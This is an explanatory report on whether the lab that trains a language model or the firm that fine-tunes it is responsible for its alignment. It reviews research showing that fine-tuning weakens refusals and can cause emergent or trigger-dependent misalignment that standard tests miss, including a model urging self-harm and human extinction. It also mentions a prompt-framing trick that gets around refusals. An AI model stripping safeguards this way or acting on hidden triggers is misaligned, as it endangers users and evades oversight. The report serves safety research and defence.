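# Who is responsible for aligning a fine-tuned AI model: the lab that trained it or the firm that adapts it

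## How a model passes from the lab to the firm that adapts it

A large language model is a program that generates text, and many companies that sell products built on one did not make the model themselves. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. So a bank or a medical software company usually starts with a model that another company has trained and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on its own data. The company that made the original model is the upstream provider, and the company that adapts it is the downstream firm.

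Before customers use a model, both the lab that trained it and the firm that adapted it have shaped its behavior, including how it responds to dangerous requests. Alignment is the training and checking that makes a model act as intended and decline seriously harmful requests. Which company has to do that work, and which is able to, depends first on what the lab gives the firm.

### From raw text to an assistant

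A model's behaviour comes from its weights, or parameters, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in a neural network. Seventy billion weights stored at two bytes each take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

Pretraining sets most of these numbers. Engineers gather a very large corpus of text and cut it into tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before it. The training program computes a loss over the T tokens of a passage,

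L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is high when the model gave the real next token a low probability, and it nudges every weight in the direction that lowers L. After trillions of tokens the result is a base model. Nothing in the formula favours a true answer over a false one, or a safe answer over a harmful one, except so far as the corpus does.

An unaligned base model generates whatever text is likely to follow its prompt. Suppose someone types, "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for my knee?" (Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking it with ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding.) The model might continue in the patient's voice, giving an age and a list of other pills. It might add three more questions, as an FAQ page would, or write a forum reply, right or wrong. It may also answer well, because recent training corpora contain many chatbot conversations. A user who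 formats the prompt as an interview with a doctor can often get a sensible reply, and the same technique works for questions that an aligned model would decline.

Alignment training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the lab writes or collects example conversations and trains the model to predict the replies, using the same loss as in pretraining. In preference training, which comes next, people or other models compare two replies to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred reply more probable. One common version, direct preference optimization, learns from these comparisons without a separate model to score the replies, as Microsoft explains to its customers. Labs also use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

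Microsoft explains these methods to customers because it sells them. A lab aligning a model and a customer adapting it both update the same weights in the same way, but with different data. A downstream firm can therefore add to the lab's alignment or erode it without intending to.

Fine-tuning comes in a heavy and a light form. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each large one. If W is a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

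W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. Take a square W with 8,192 rows, a typical size in a 70-billion-parameter model. It holds about 67 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes LoRA as approximating the original matrix with a lower-rank one, which is a little off: the original stays whole, and only the change to it has low rank. Anyone who holds both parts can take the addition away and test the original alone. A small file can still make a large difference to what the model generates.

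### A firm that answers patients' messages

The rest of this report uses the example of a firm that sells messaging software to clinics. The firm takes a 70-billion-parameter model that a lab trained on 15 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of its own data, mostly old messages from patients with the clinicians' replies. The finished product replies to patients' messages.

How much of the training is the firm's? A standard rule of thumb puts training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), at six per parameter per token:

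- The maker's run: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- The firm's run: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The firm's share of the training is one part in 150,000. Three passes over the data would raise it to one in 50,000, and LoRA would lower it somewhat. EU law uses figures like these in deciding which company counts as a model's provider. But they are a poor guide to influence over this product, because the firm's share includes nearly all the training specifically about answering these clinics' patients.

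### Four ways to hand over a model

Some upstream providers publish the unaligned base model as open weights, which anyone may download, run and change. In September 2025, two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as an example of a language system. The larger Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, which makes it very similar to the model in the clinic example. It comes in two versions, a raw base and one trained to follow instructions. A firm that downloads the raw base has to make it refuse requests where necessary, use the right tone and refer worried patients to a doctor.

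A firm with less time downloads a model that its maker has already aligned. The most prominent current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, described it as a 3-trillion-parameter post-trained version of July's Kimi K3, with the weights due on 4 November 2026. By early December, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", rated it the best model with downloadable weights. Moonshot deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), so a firm that downloads it gets some safety work already done.

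The fullest account of what a downstream firm does with such a file is the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, built a coding model on an older Kimi, Moonshot's 1.04-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. (Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its "base model", meaning only the starting point; it could already work as a coding agent.) Cursor first continued the pretraining on a mix of mostly code and added a short round of supervised fine-tuning. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions, with all the weights trainable. Cursor chose the rewards, which covered correct code, style, communication and even to-do items that the model created and left unfinished. It also wrote its own tests. On its main benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Cursor's model scored 61.3. Smaller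 tests checked how the model handled situations such as ambiguous prompts, interruptions and questions where it should leave the code alone. All these tests measure whether the product is good to work with.

The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports, citing Cursor employee Lee Robinson, that only about a quarter of the model's pretraining came from the Kimi base. Cursor's share is therefore far larger than the clinic firm's one part in 150,000. Both cases are called "fine-tuning", but the same division of duties probably doesn't suit them equally well.

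Cursor's launch post of 19 March 2026 did not name Kimi, so buyers could not tell from it whose model Cursor had adapted. A co-founder later called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. In a reply reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was using Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Adapting an open-weight model can therefore also involve a contract and a third company. Cursor used the same approach for its next model, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes, and then began taking on the lab's role itself. In June 2026 it announced a model of more than 1.5 trillion parameters, pretrained on over 100,000 graphics processors, according to the Chinese technology report *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (机器之心, 2026). Cursor became part of SpaceX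 on 14 August (Cursor, 2026).

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer doesn't receive the model's weights. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, the firm uploads a file of example conversations and picks a model and a method. Microsoft trains the model using LoRA, which takes minutes to hours, and saves a checkpoint (a working copy of the model) after each pass through the data. The firm then deploys the result on Microsoft's servers and pays for hosting by the hour. The firm must provide at least ten examples, though Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands. Each file must be under 512 megabytes. Since 100 million tokens of English take up roughly 400 megabytes, the clinic firm's whole archive would just about fit in one upload.

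The models on offer include OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an aligned model the same size as the one in the clinic example. In May 2026 Microsoft also opened reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to approved customers. Microsoft trained none of these models. When one company hosts a model that another company made, the host has some of the control one would expect the maker to have.

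The provider decides when fine-tuning ends. OpenAI is closing its own self-serve fine-tuning service. Under the schedule in its *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and nobody will be able to start a new job after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the underlying model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. Microsoft has instead extended training on gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini for current customers, hundreds of whom use fine-tuned versions, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) on its Foundry blog.

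Amazon sells something in between, called Nova Forge, which its cloud business, AWS, made generally available on 2 December 2025. Customers can start from early checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models, taken during pretraining, mid-training or post-training, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025). Amazon calls the approach "open training" and the resulting models "Novellas". The product page, AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, says starting early helps because a pretrained checkpoint learns a new domain more readily than a finished model. New training can overwrite old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and AWS lets customers blend Amazon's training data with their own to reduce it. Reddit uses the service for content moderation and Nimbus Therapeutics uses it for drug discovery.

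A Nova Forge customer can run supervised fine-tuning on Nova's base checkpoint or on the instruction-tuned model, so a downstream firm can adapt an unaligned base model without it leaving Amazon's servers. *Amazon Nova Forge*, the AWS manual for the service, lists a toolkit for aligning the custom model to Amazon's responsible AI guidelines during training and for moderating its responses afterwards. The announcement says customers can implement custom guardrails, which suggests that they are optional. AWS also promises that "every model you build stays yours". But the finished model runs at a private address in the customer's AWS account, and Info-Tech Research Group points out that the AWS documentation describes no way to export the weights, so the firm can apparently run its model only there.

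### Who controls what

| | Open weights, raw base | Open weights, aligned model | Hosted fine-tuning | Early checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Lab: pretraining. Firm: everything after, alignment included | Lab: pretraining and alignment. Firm: its additions | Lab: pretraining and alignment. Firm: the files it uploads | Lab: training up to the checkpoint. Firm: its own data, with lab data to blend in |
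| Weights | Firm has a full copy | Firm has a full copy | Provider or host | On the provider's cloud, in the firm's account |
| Testing | Firm, for nearly all behaviour | Lab tests the original; firm tests its version | Lab tests the original; host can check the result; firm tests it for its own use | Lab tests its own models; firm tests its version, with the provider's tools |
| Serving | Firm, or a host it hires | Firm, or a host it hires | Provider or host | Provider's cloud |
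| Monitoring | Firm, if anyone | Firm, if anyone | Provider or host, and firm | Firm sets response controls; provider runs the servers |
| Withdrawal | Firm can stop its own service; nobody can recall the copies | Firm can stop its own service; nobody can recall the copies | Provider or host, or firm | Provider or firm |

The lower rows of the table depend almost entirely on where the weights are held. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers cannot recall open weights, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring. By contrast, when Cursor tested rival models for comparison, safety filters run by OpenAI blocked five of the tasks it gave GPT-5.4 and three it gave GPT-5.3 Codex. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* scores those tasks as zero. A firm running downloaded weights on its own machines has such a filter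 only if it installs one.

Whether the model arrives aligned mostly affects the rows on data and testing. A raw base model would have to learn from the clinic firm's 100 million tokens both how to be an assistant and how to talk to patients. An aligned model only needs adjusting, and the firm may reasonably suppose that somebody has already checked how it handles a question about overdoses, though that check covered the weights before the firm changed them.

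Suppose the patient on warfarin sends the question about ibuprofen to the clinic firm's product, and it replies that ibuprofen is fine. The patient takes ibuprofen for a week and is hospitalized with a bleed.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, treat any output of an adapted model as a joint product of the original developer and the company that customised it, with the customiser's share growing as the changes get deeper. They propose keeping a copy of the original model and asking it the same question. If the original behaves well under standard tests, they argue, it is reasonable to trace the fault to the customising. This is a sensible first step for an aligned model, but it helps much less with a raw base model, which nobody expected to behave well. Even with an aligned model, the comparison may not settle whether the lab that trained it, the firm that adapted it,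 or the host that ran the fine-tuning and served the result is responsible. The original might give the right warning about ibuprofen nine times in ten, while the firm's archive might hold hundreds of replies in which a clinician, with the patient's chart open, correctly told someone that ibuprofen was fine. Fine-tuning on those replies could make the warning rarer, even though every reply was correct and the lab's own tests were sound.

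## What customer fine-tuning does to a model that was already aligned

A firm that fine-tunes an aligned model is relying on the lab's alignment work to survive the fine-tuning. The clinic firm wants replies that read like its clinicians' and does not intend to weaken the model's alignment. Researchers have measured the effects of such training since 2023 and found that it often weakens alignment, occasionally strengthens it, and can do damage that the usual tests miss.

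### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) started this line of research with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, and then gave them 330 harmful instructions of kinds that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The harmfulness rate is the share of replies graded 5.

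Qi and colleagues' most quoted result is that someone could deliberately undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, for under $0.20. Their tests with ordinary data matter more for a well-meaning firm. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public datasets of everyday instructions with helpful answers. A single pass over Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and a pass over Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly.

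The accidental loss was much smaller than the deliberate one, but it is harder to prevent by filtering customers' uploads for harmful examples, because Alpaca contains very few. Routine engineering choices also affected the loss. Llama-2 generally lost more when Qi and colleagues used a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights larger, or updated the weights after smaller batches of examples.

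Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same experiments, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is much closer in risk to an open one than policymakers assumed. That was a fair conclusion from tests of two 2023 models. Labs have since changed their safety training, so the old percentages are a poor guide to a model that a firm would buy today.

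A broader and more recent measurement comes from Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected models that other people had already fine-tuned and shared on Hugging Face, a public site for models: 121 versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and 92 of Google's Gemma3-12B. They put 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories to every version and to the two originals, and had another model grade the replies on the same five-point scale. For each version and category they then computed

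Δ = (average score of the fine-tuned version) − (average score of the original)

so a positive Δ means that the version complies more with harmful requests than the original did.

In many categories the fine-tuned versions became less safe on average, and for Qwen3-14B the shifts were relatively large in disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. In copyright, however, both families became safer on average, and the same category could move differently in the two families. In many categories the standard deviation across versions was larger than the average shift. If the shifts roughly follow a bell curve, more than 16% of the versions in such a category were safer than the original, even if the average got worse. A firm therefore can't assume that the average effect of fine-tuning on Qwen3-14B applies to its own product.

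These 213 versions are not a representative sample of what customers build. They include medical and legal assistants, but 17 of the Qwen versions are checkpoints from a single research group's training runs, several others come from projects that trained the model to refuse more, and one Gemma version is named after a dataset of deliberately insecure code. Some of the spread must come from this mixture.

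Tests made of harmful requests also can't show whether a model still gives safety warnings when it answers harmless questions, such as a patient on warfarin asking about ibuprofen. A fine-tuned model could refuse all 1,523 harmful requests yet no longer warn that patient about bleeding.

### When every training example is sound

Correct replies in the clinic firm's archive could still teach the model to give other patients bad advice. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of failure in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They started from the premise that the same advice can be right in one setting and wrong in another. For example, "keep all the data" is good advice for a scientist, but an app company that followed it might violate its users' privacy.

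They built three pairs of settings:

- **Gender equality:** the training examples covered animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal, and the test questions covered people, for instance at work.
- **Privacy:** the training examples recommended keeping or sharing research data and open-source code, and the test questions concerned personal data.
- **Physical safety:** the training examples described risky acts as facts, such as animals leaping from cliffs or soldiers in combat, and the test questions asked what people should do.

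For each pair, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training questions with answers and 1,000 test questions. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, checked the training answers, and the researchers removed those it flagged as misaligned (generally under 1%). They fine-tuned four small open models, each three times with different random seeds. GPT-5.6 Luna scored the replies from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and a coherent reply that scored 70 or more counted as misaligned. The table gives the percentage of misaligned replies before and after fine-tuning.

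| Test questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.6 → 29.2 | 3.0 → 43.6 | 3.4 → 51.1 |
| Privacy | 1.0 → 11.9 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 2.2 → 28.2 |
| Physical safety | 6.9 → 18.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 | 25.8 → 31.4 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

On gender equality, fine-tuning raised misalignment from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, although every training example was appropriate in its own setting. The result for the Llama models on physical safety is much weaker. They already gave misaligned replies to more than a fifth of those questions, and fine-tuning added only about six percentage points.

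In one published example, a training answer carried over to a situation where it was wrong. The training question asked whether a wildlife survey should filter out background sounds or keep them, and the answer was to keep the full recordings. The matching test question asked whether a smart-home service should get explicit consent before keeping background sounds from people's homes. The original Llama-3-8B recommended getting consent, but the fine-tuned version advised keeping the raw recordings with timestamps, on the grounds that background noise can reveal when people are home.

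Ordinary alignment tests would probably not have caught any of this. The fine-tuned models scored close to the originals on three general benchmarks. Training on one setting also did little harm in the other two. The main exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose privacy failures rose from 2.4% to 13% after training on physical safety. Some side effects were good. Training on animal breeding reduced Llama-3-8B's misaligned answers about physical safety from 20.9% to 11.7%.

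These percentages don't measure how often the clinic firm's users would meet the problem, because the test questions were written to be as close as possible to the training data and then revised to be harder. When Bakman and colleagues reworded the questions, misalignment usually fell but generally stayed well above its original level. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

But the effect appeared after fine-tuning on data that nobody had designed to cause it. The Dolly dataset contains questions such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned on 391 Dolly examples whose answers compare options and choose among them, then asked matching questions about which job applicants to avoid. Misalignment rose more than after training on 391 random Dolly examples.

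Medicine was not one of the three settings, so the size of the effect on clinical messages is unknown. But a clinic's archive has the conditions that could produce it, since two patients can ask almost the same question and need different answers.

### When some of the training data is bad

Fine-tuning on flawed examples can cause a different failure. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it didn't mention to the user. The model then gave harmful replies to questions that had nothing to do with code. It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). When narrow training changes a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training, it is called emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. The model misbehaved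 in 20% of its answers to eight questions the researchers had selected, and in 6% of its answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Later work has found the effect with wrong advice in several fields and in some, but not all, other models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models with two random seeds each. To separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of fine-tuning itself, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were clearly worse than their secure-code copies on both seeds. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67).

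Domingues and colleagues didn't find that pattern. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, such as insecure code, wrong mathematics and bad financial advice, and tested each for eight kinds of misbehaviour on subjects outside the training data. If r is the rate of some misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now misbehaves every time. Averaged over everything, it ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, one of the smaller models, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to size. Neither extreme is quite what it seems. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. In Qwen3.8-27B, the fine-tuning adjusted the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers, because the model's design differs from the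 others', and this may have blunted the training. Still, it would be rash to pick a small model on the strength of the earlier correlation.

As a control for 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers, and those copies hardly shifted. This is the most reassuring finding for a careful firm, because it suggests that good data does not produce *broad* misalignment, at least in these models and with this fairly gentle training. The models could still have context confusion, which broad tests mostly fail to detect.

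However, a firm's archive is rarely all good. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were normal and 20%, all for fish dishes, contained something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When they gave the same questions a sea setting, some answers were misaligned. For example, 8.7% of replies were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, compared with 0% for a road trip. The misalignment extended beyond poisonous recipes, but it appeared only when the prompt resembled the bad part of the training data.

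For the clinic firm, the equivalent would be one clinic whose old messages gave reckless advice about one drug. A patch of bad data may be especially harmful when the data is medical. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, every one became significantly more misaligned, compared with 28% of the runs on insecure code. Part of the gap is probably due to their test, whose questions about harm and safety are closer to medicine than to programming. All of these experiments used large amounts of deliberately bad data, so they don't show how many honest mistakes it would take to misalign a model.

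### Why a small change spreads

The simplest explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which the new training overwrites some of the alignment. This fits what Qi and colleagues saw with harmless data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, consider it a partial explanation of emergent misalignment too, since harmless data can cause a little of that. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that started out best aligned lost the most alignment, as one would expect if there was more to forget, but they caution that those models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Forgetting explains the poisoned fish recipes less well, because that model behaved badly only when a prompt mentioned the sea.

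On a second account, the original model already contains the makings of a bad character, and narrow training on bad examples strengthens it. The best evidence comes from experiments on activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in those activations that exist before any fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model with no fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of replies. Together, these results are strong evidence that the directions influence the model's behaviour.

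The implied purpose of the training data also seems to matter. When the same flawed code is presented as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappears. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on that version, still misbehaved when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

Other researchers look to the training process. Schreiber and Goldstein think the main problem with insecure code is too much training, because their models had usually learned almost the whole task before they became misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report a less encouraging result. They tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned.

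Context confusion seems to work differently. Suppose h is the list of numbers that stands for a question at some point inside the model, and W is the next weight matrix, so that the output is Wh. Fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, and the output moves by

(W + ΔW)h − Wh = ΔWh

If two questions have nearly the same h, the same update moves them in nearly the same way, even if one is about wildlife recordings and the other about a family's living room. This is only an intuition, because a real model has many layers and isn't linear, but Bakman and colleagues tested it. They found that training and test questions started out very similar inside the original models and that fine-tuning shifted them similarly. When they reduced the similarity during training, misalignment fell substantially in most cases. The internal features behind the three kinds of failure had almost nothing in common, whereas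 earlier work on emergent misalignment had found closely similar features across datasets. A single "bad character" therefore probably doesn't cause all three. Zhang and colleagues found a moderate-to-high overlap between the shifts in training and test prompts for emergent misalignment too, which suggests that the two phenomena share at least part of a mechanism.

Domingues and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested these accounts against each other on the same models and data. Who is at fault depends partly on which account is right. If fine-tuning strengthens a bad character that was already in the model, the lab is better placed than its customers to find and weaken it. If the cause is instead a resemblance between two kinds of question, the problem depends on the firm's data, which the lab may never see.

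### Training methods that keep more of the alignment

The oldest remedy is to mix safety examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, into the customer's data. Bakman and colleagues also tried a more targeted mix, using good answers from the setting where the model was failing.

Two other remedies change only how long or how fast the model trains. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each open model every five steps during a run of about 40 steps, and looked for the last copy that was no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. They couldn't get intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default.

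Kaczér and colleagues compared several methods that a provider could build into a fine-tuning service. The first adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L(task) + λ · D(new model, original model)

D measures how far the two models' next-token probabilities have diverged on the training text, and λ sets how much weight that difference gets. LoRA avoids the need to store a second model, because switching off the added matrices restores the original. A second method pushes the model's activations towards an "evil" direction only during training. Because the push already supplies the bad trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through training prompts that tell the model it is a malicious assistant. Later prompts omit that statement.

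Their own proposal chooses which ordinary examples to mix in. For each candidate they compute

s = (L(misaligned) − L(aligned)) / (L(aligned) + ε)

where the two losses show how badly a set of deliberately misaligned models and the aligned original predict the answer, and ε is a small constant that keeps a chance low value from dominating. Examples with a high s are those that a misaligned model predicts especially badly. They leave out refusals, which otherwise crowd the top of the list and make the model less coherent.

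| Method | What it achieved | What it cost, or where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| General safety examples | With 500 added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 19.7% instead of 31.8% (Qi and colleagues) | Still far above the original 5.5%, and 1,000 examples did no better. No reliable effect on context confusion (Bakman and colleagues) |
| Examples from the affected setting | 10 to 50 per 1,000 training examples brought misalignment back to its original level (Bakman and colleagues) | The firm has to know in advance which setting is at risk |
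| Stopping early | Avoided emergent misalignment from insecure code (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Kept 93% of the task skill on average and 75% in the worst case. Failed for reckless medical advice unless the model gave up much of the task |
| Lower learning rate | Removed 76.5% of GPT-4o's misalignment (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Kept 97.7% of task performance, in a test of a single setting |
| Penalty for drifting | Prevented emergent misalignment (Kaczér and colleagues) | Held back learning of harmless tasks that differ a lot from what the model already does |
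| "Evil" direction during training | Prevented emergent misalignment (Kaczér and colleagues) | Could stop the model learning at all in reinforcement learning |
| Inoculation prompting | Worked well in a 32-billion-parameter model, less well in one with 7 billion (Kaczér and colleagues) | Similar prompts can bring the misalignment back (Dubiński and colleagues) |
| Chosen ordinary examples | Best overall in the comparison (Kaczér and colleagues) | More data to train on, and some loss of coherence |

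The successes in the table should be discounted somewhat, because a method can hide a problem from the test instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when they told a model trained on only 20% insecure code to format its answers as Python code, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned. Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code, as a firm might do to repair a model, didn't remove this trigger, even with 10,000 examples. After inoculation prompting, an instruction that resembled the one used in training could also trigger misaligned answers, even if it meant the opposite. The methods still lowered the rate of misalignment even when the trigger was present, but a clean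 result on standard questions is weak evidence that they removed the problem.

For the clinic firm, the cheapest precaution is probably the targeted one. It could start with questions where the right answer depends on the patient's chart, write a few dozen good replies to patients on warfarin and other risky drugs, and add them to the archive. Bakman and colleagues also almost eliminated the problem without retraining, by putting between 2 and 32 good examples from the affected setting before each question. The exception was Llama-3-8B on gender equality. Neither precaution helps with a setting that nobody at the firm has thought of.

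Where the training happens determines which of the other methods the firm can use. With open weights, the firm can use all of them if it has the expertise. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider or host has to build in the drift penalty and the changes to activations. Stopping early also depends on the provider or host. Microsoft, for example, saves a checkpoint once per pass through the training data. That would have been too late for DeepSeek-V3.1, which was already becoming misaligned about a fifth of the way through its only pass in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment.

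## Whether a downstream firm can align a base model that arrives unaligned

If the clinic firm downloads the base version of its 70-billion-parameter model, which hasn't been aligned, it has to do all the alignment itself. The methods are public and the computing costs little. Most of the money goes on expert time, and researchers disagree about how deeply the alignment changes the model.

### What the firm has to do

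The work starts with a behaviour specification, a document that states what the product should do. One rule might be that the model never tells a patient two drugs are safe together without seeing the patient's medication list. Another might cover how the model should respond to someone who mentions an overdose. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the documents they use for their own models, so the firm can borrow the general parts. Writing the rest requires clinicians, and probably a lawyer, but no skill in machine learning.

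The firm next needs demonstrations, which are example conversations that follow the specification. Its archive holds plenty of replies about symptoms but probably very few refusals, since patients rarely ask their clinic how to make a poison. Public data can fill that gap. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used an open collection of 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety. For preference training, it added 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies, including 26,000 about safety.

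Preference data is easy to produce in some fields. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) had each model write several programs for the same task, ran them, and paired one that passed with one that failed. That gave them roughly 33,000 to 70,000 pairs per model without any human judges. Medical advice can't be tested this way, so someone qualified has to read both replies in each pair.

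The training software is free. *AlignTune*, a toolkit by Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), supports training on demonstrations and preference pairs, as well as reinforcement learning, and a minimal run takes a few lines of code. It includes 43 ready-made reward functions, one of them for medical accuracy, though that function doesn't replace a clinician's review. The firm still needs an engineer who knows the field. Lyngkhoi and colleagues warn that two popular training libraries can interfere with each other, so that identical settings give different training depending on which library the program loads first, and a newcomer could easily miss this.

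Computing is a minor expense. Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, and each run took roughly 20,000 hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.14 × 10¹⁸ per chip-hour. At the same rate:

- The clinic firm's 100 million tokens: 4.2 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 1.14 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 37 chip-hours
- A full assistant course of 4 billion tokens, about what Tice and colleagues used for demonstrations: 1.7 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.14 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1,500 chip-hours

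At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the longer course costs about $4,500. Preference training and failed runs would add to that.

Testing is harder to do cheaply, because the worst failures are rare. If the model leaves out a necessary warning with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ 3 / p

To be 95% confident that the model omits the warning less than once in 1,000 times, the firm has to test it on about 3,000 relevant questions and see no failures. The firm has to repeat the test after every significant retraining, and for every kind of mistake it wants to hold to the same limit.

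Finally, the firm can add filters, separate programs that read the patient's message or the draft reply and block it or pass it to a person. A filter can catch problems that remain after training. It could, for instance, send every reply that names a drug to a pharmacist. That protects patients well, but it also removes some of the reason for buying the software.

The table gives a rough budget for the clinic firm. It assumes $100 an hour for clinicians, and the quantities are illustrative.

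| Step | Material | Who does it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A few pages of rules | Clinicians, a lawyer | 100 hours: $10,000 |
| Demonstrations | 1,000 new replies at 20 minutes each, plus public data | Clinicians | 333 hours: $33,000 |
| Preference data | 10,000 pairs at 3 minutes each, plus public data | Clinicians | 500 hours: $50,000 |
| Training | The data above | Machine-learning engineer | 1,500 chip-hours: $4,500, plus salary |
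| Testing | 3,000 replies at 2 minutes each | Clinicians | 100 hours: $10,000 per round |
| Filters | Messages that the filter should catch | Software engineers, staff who review flagged messages | Continues as long as the product does |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but a firm that already employs clinicians could still afford the work, which would cost a tiny fraction of what it takes to develop a leading model. This much work may not be enough to align a base model, however.

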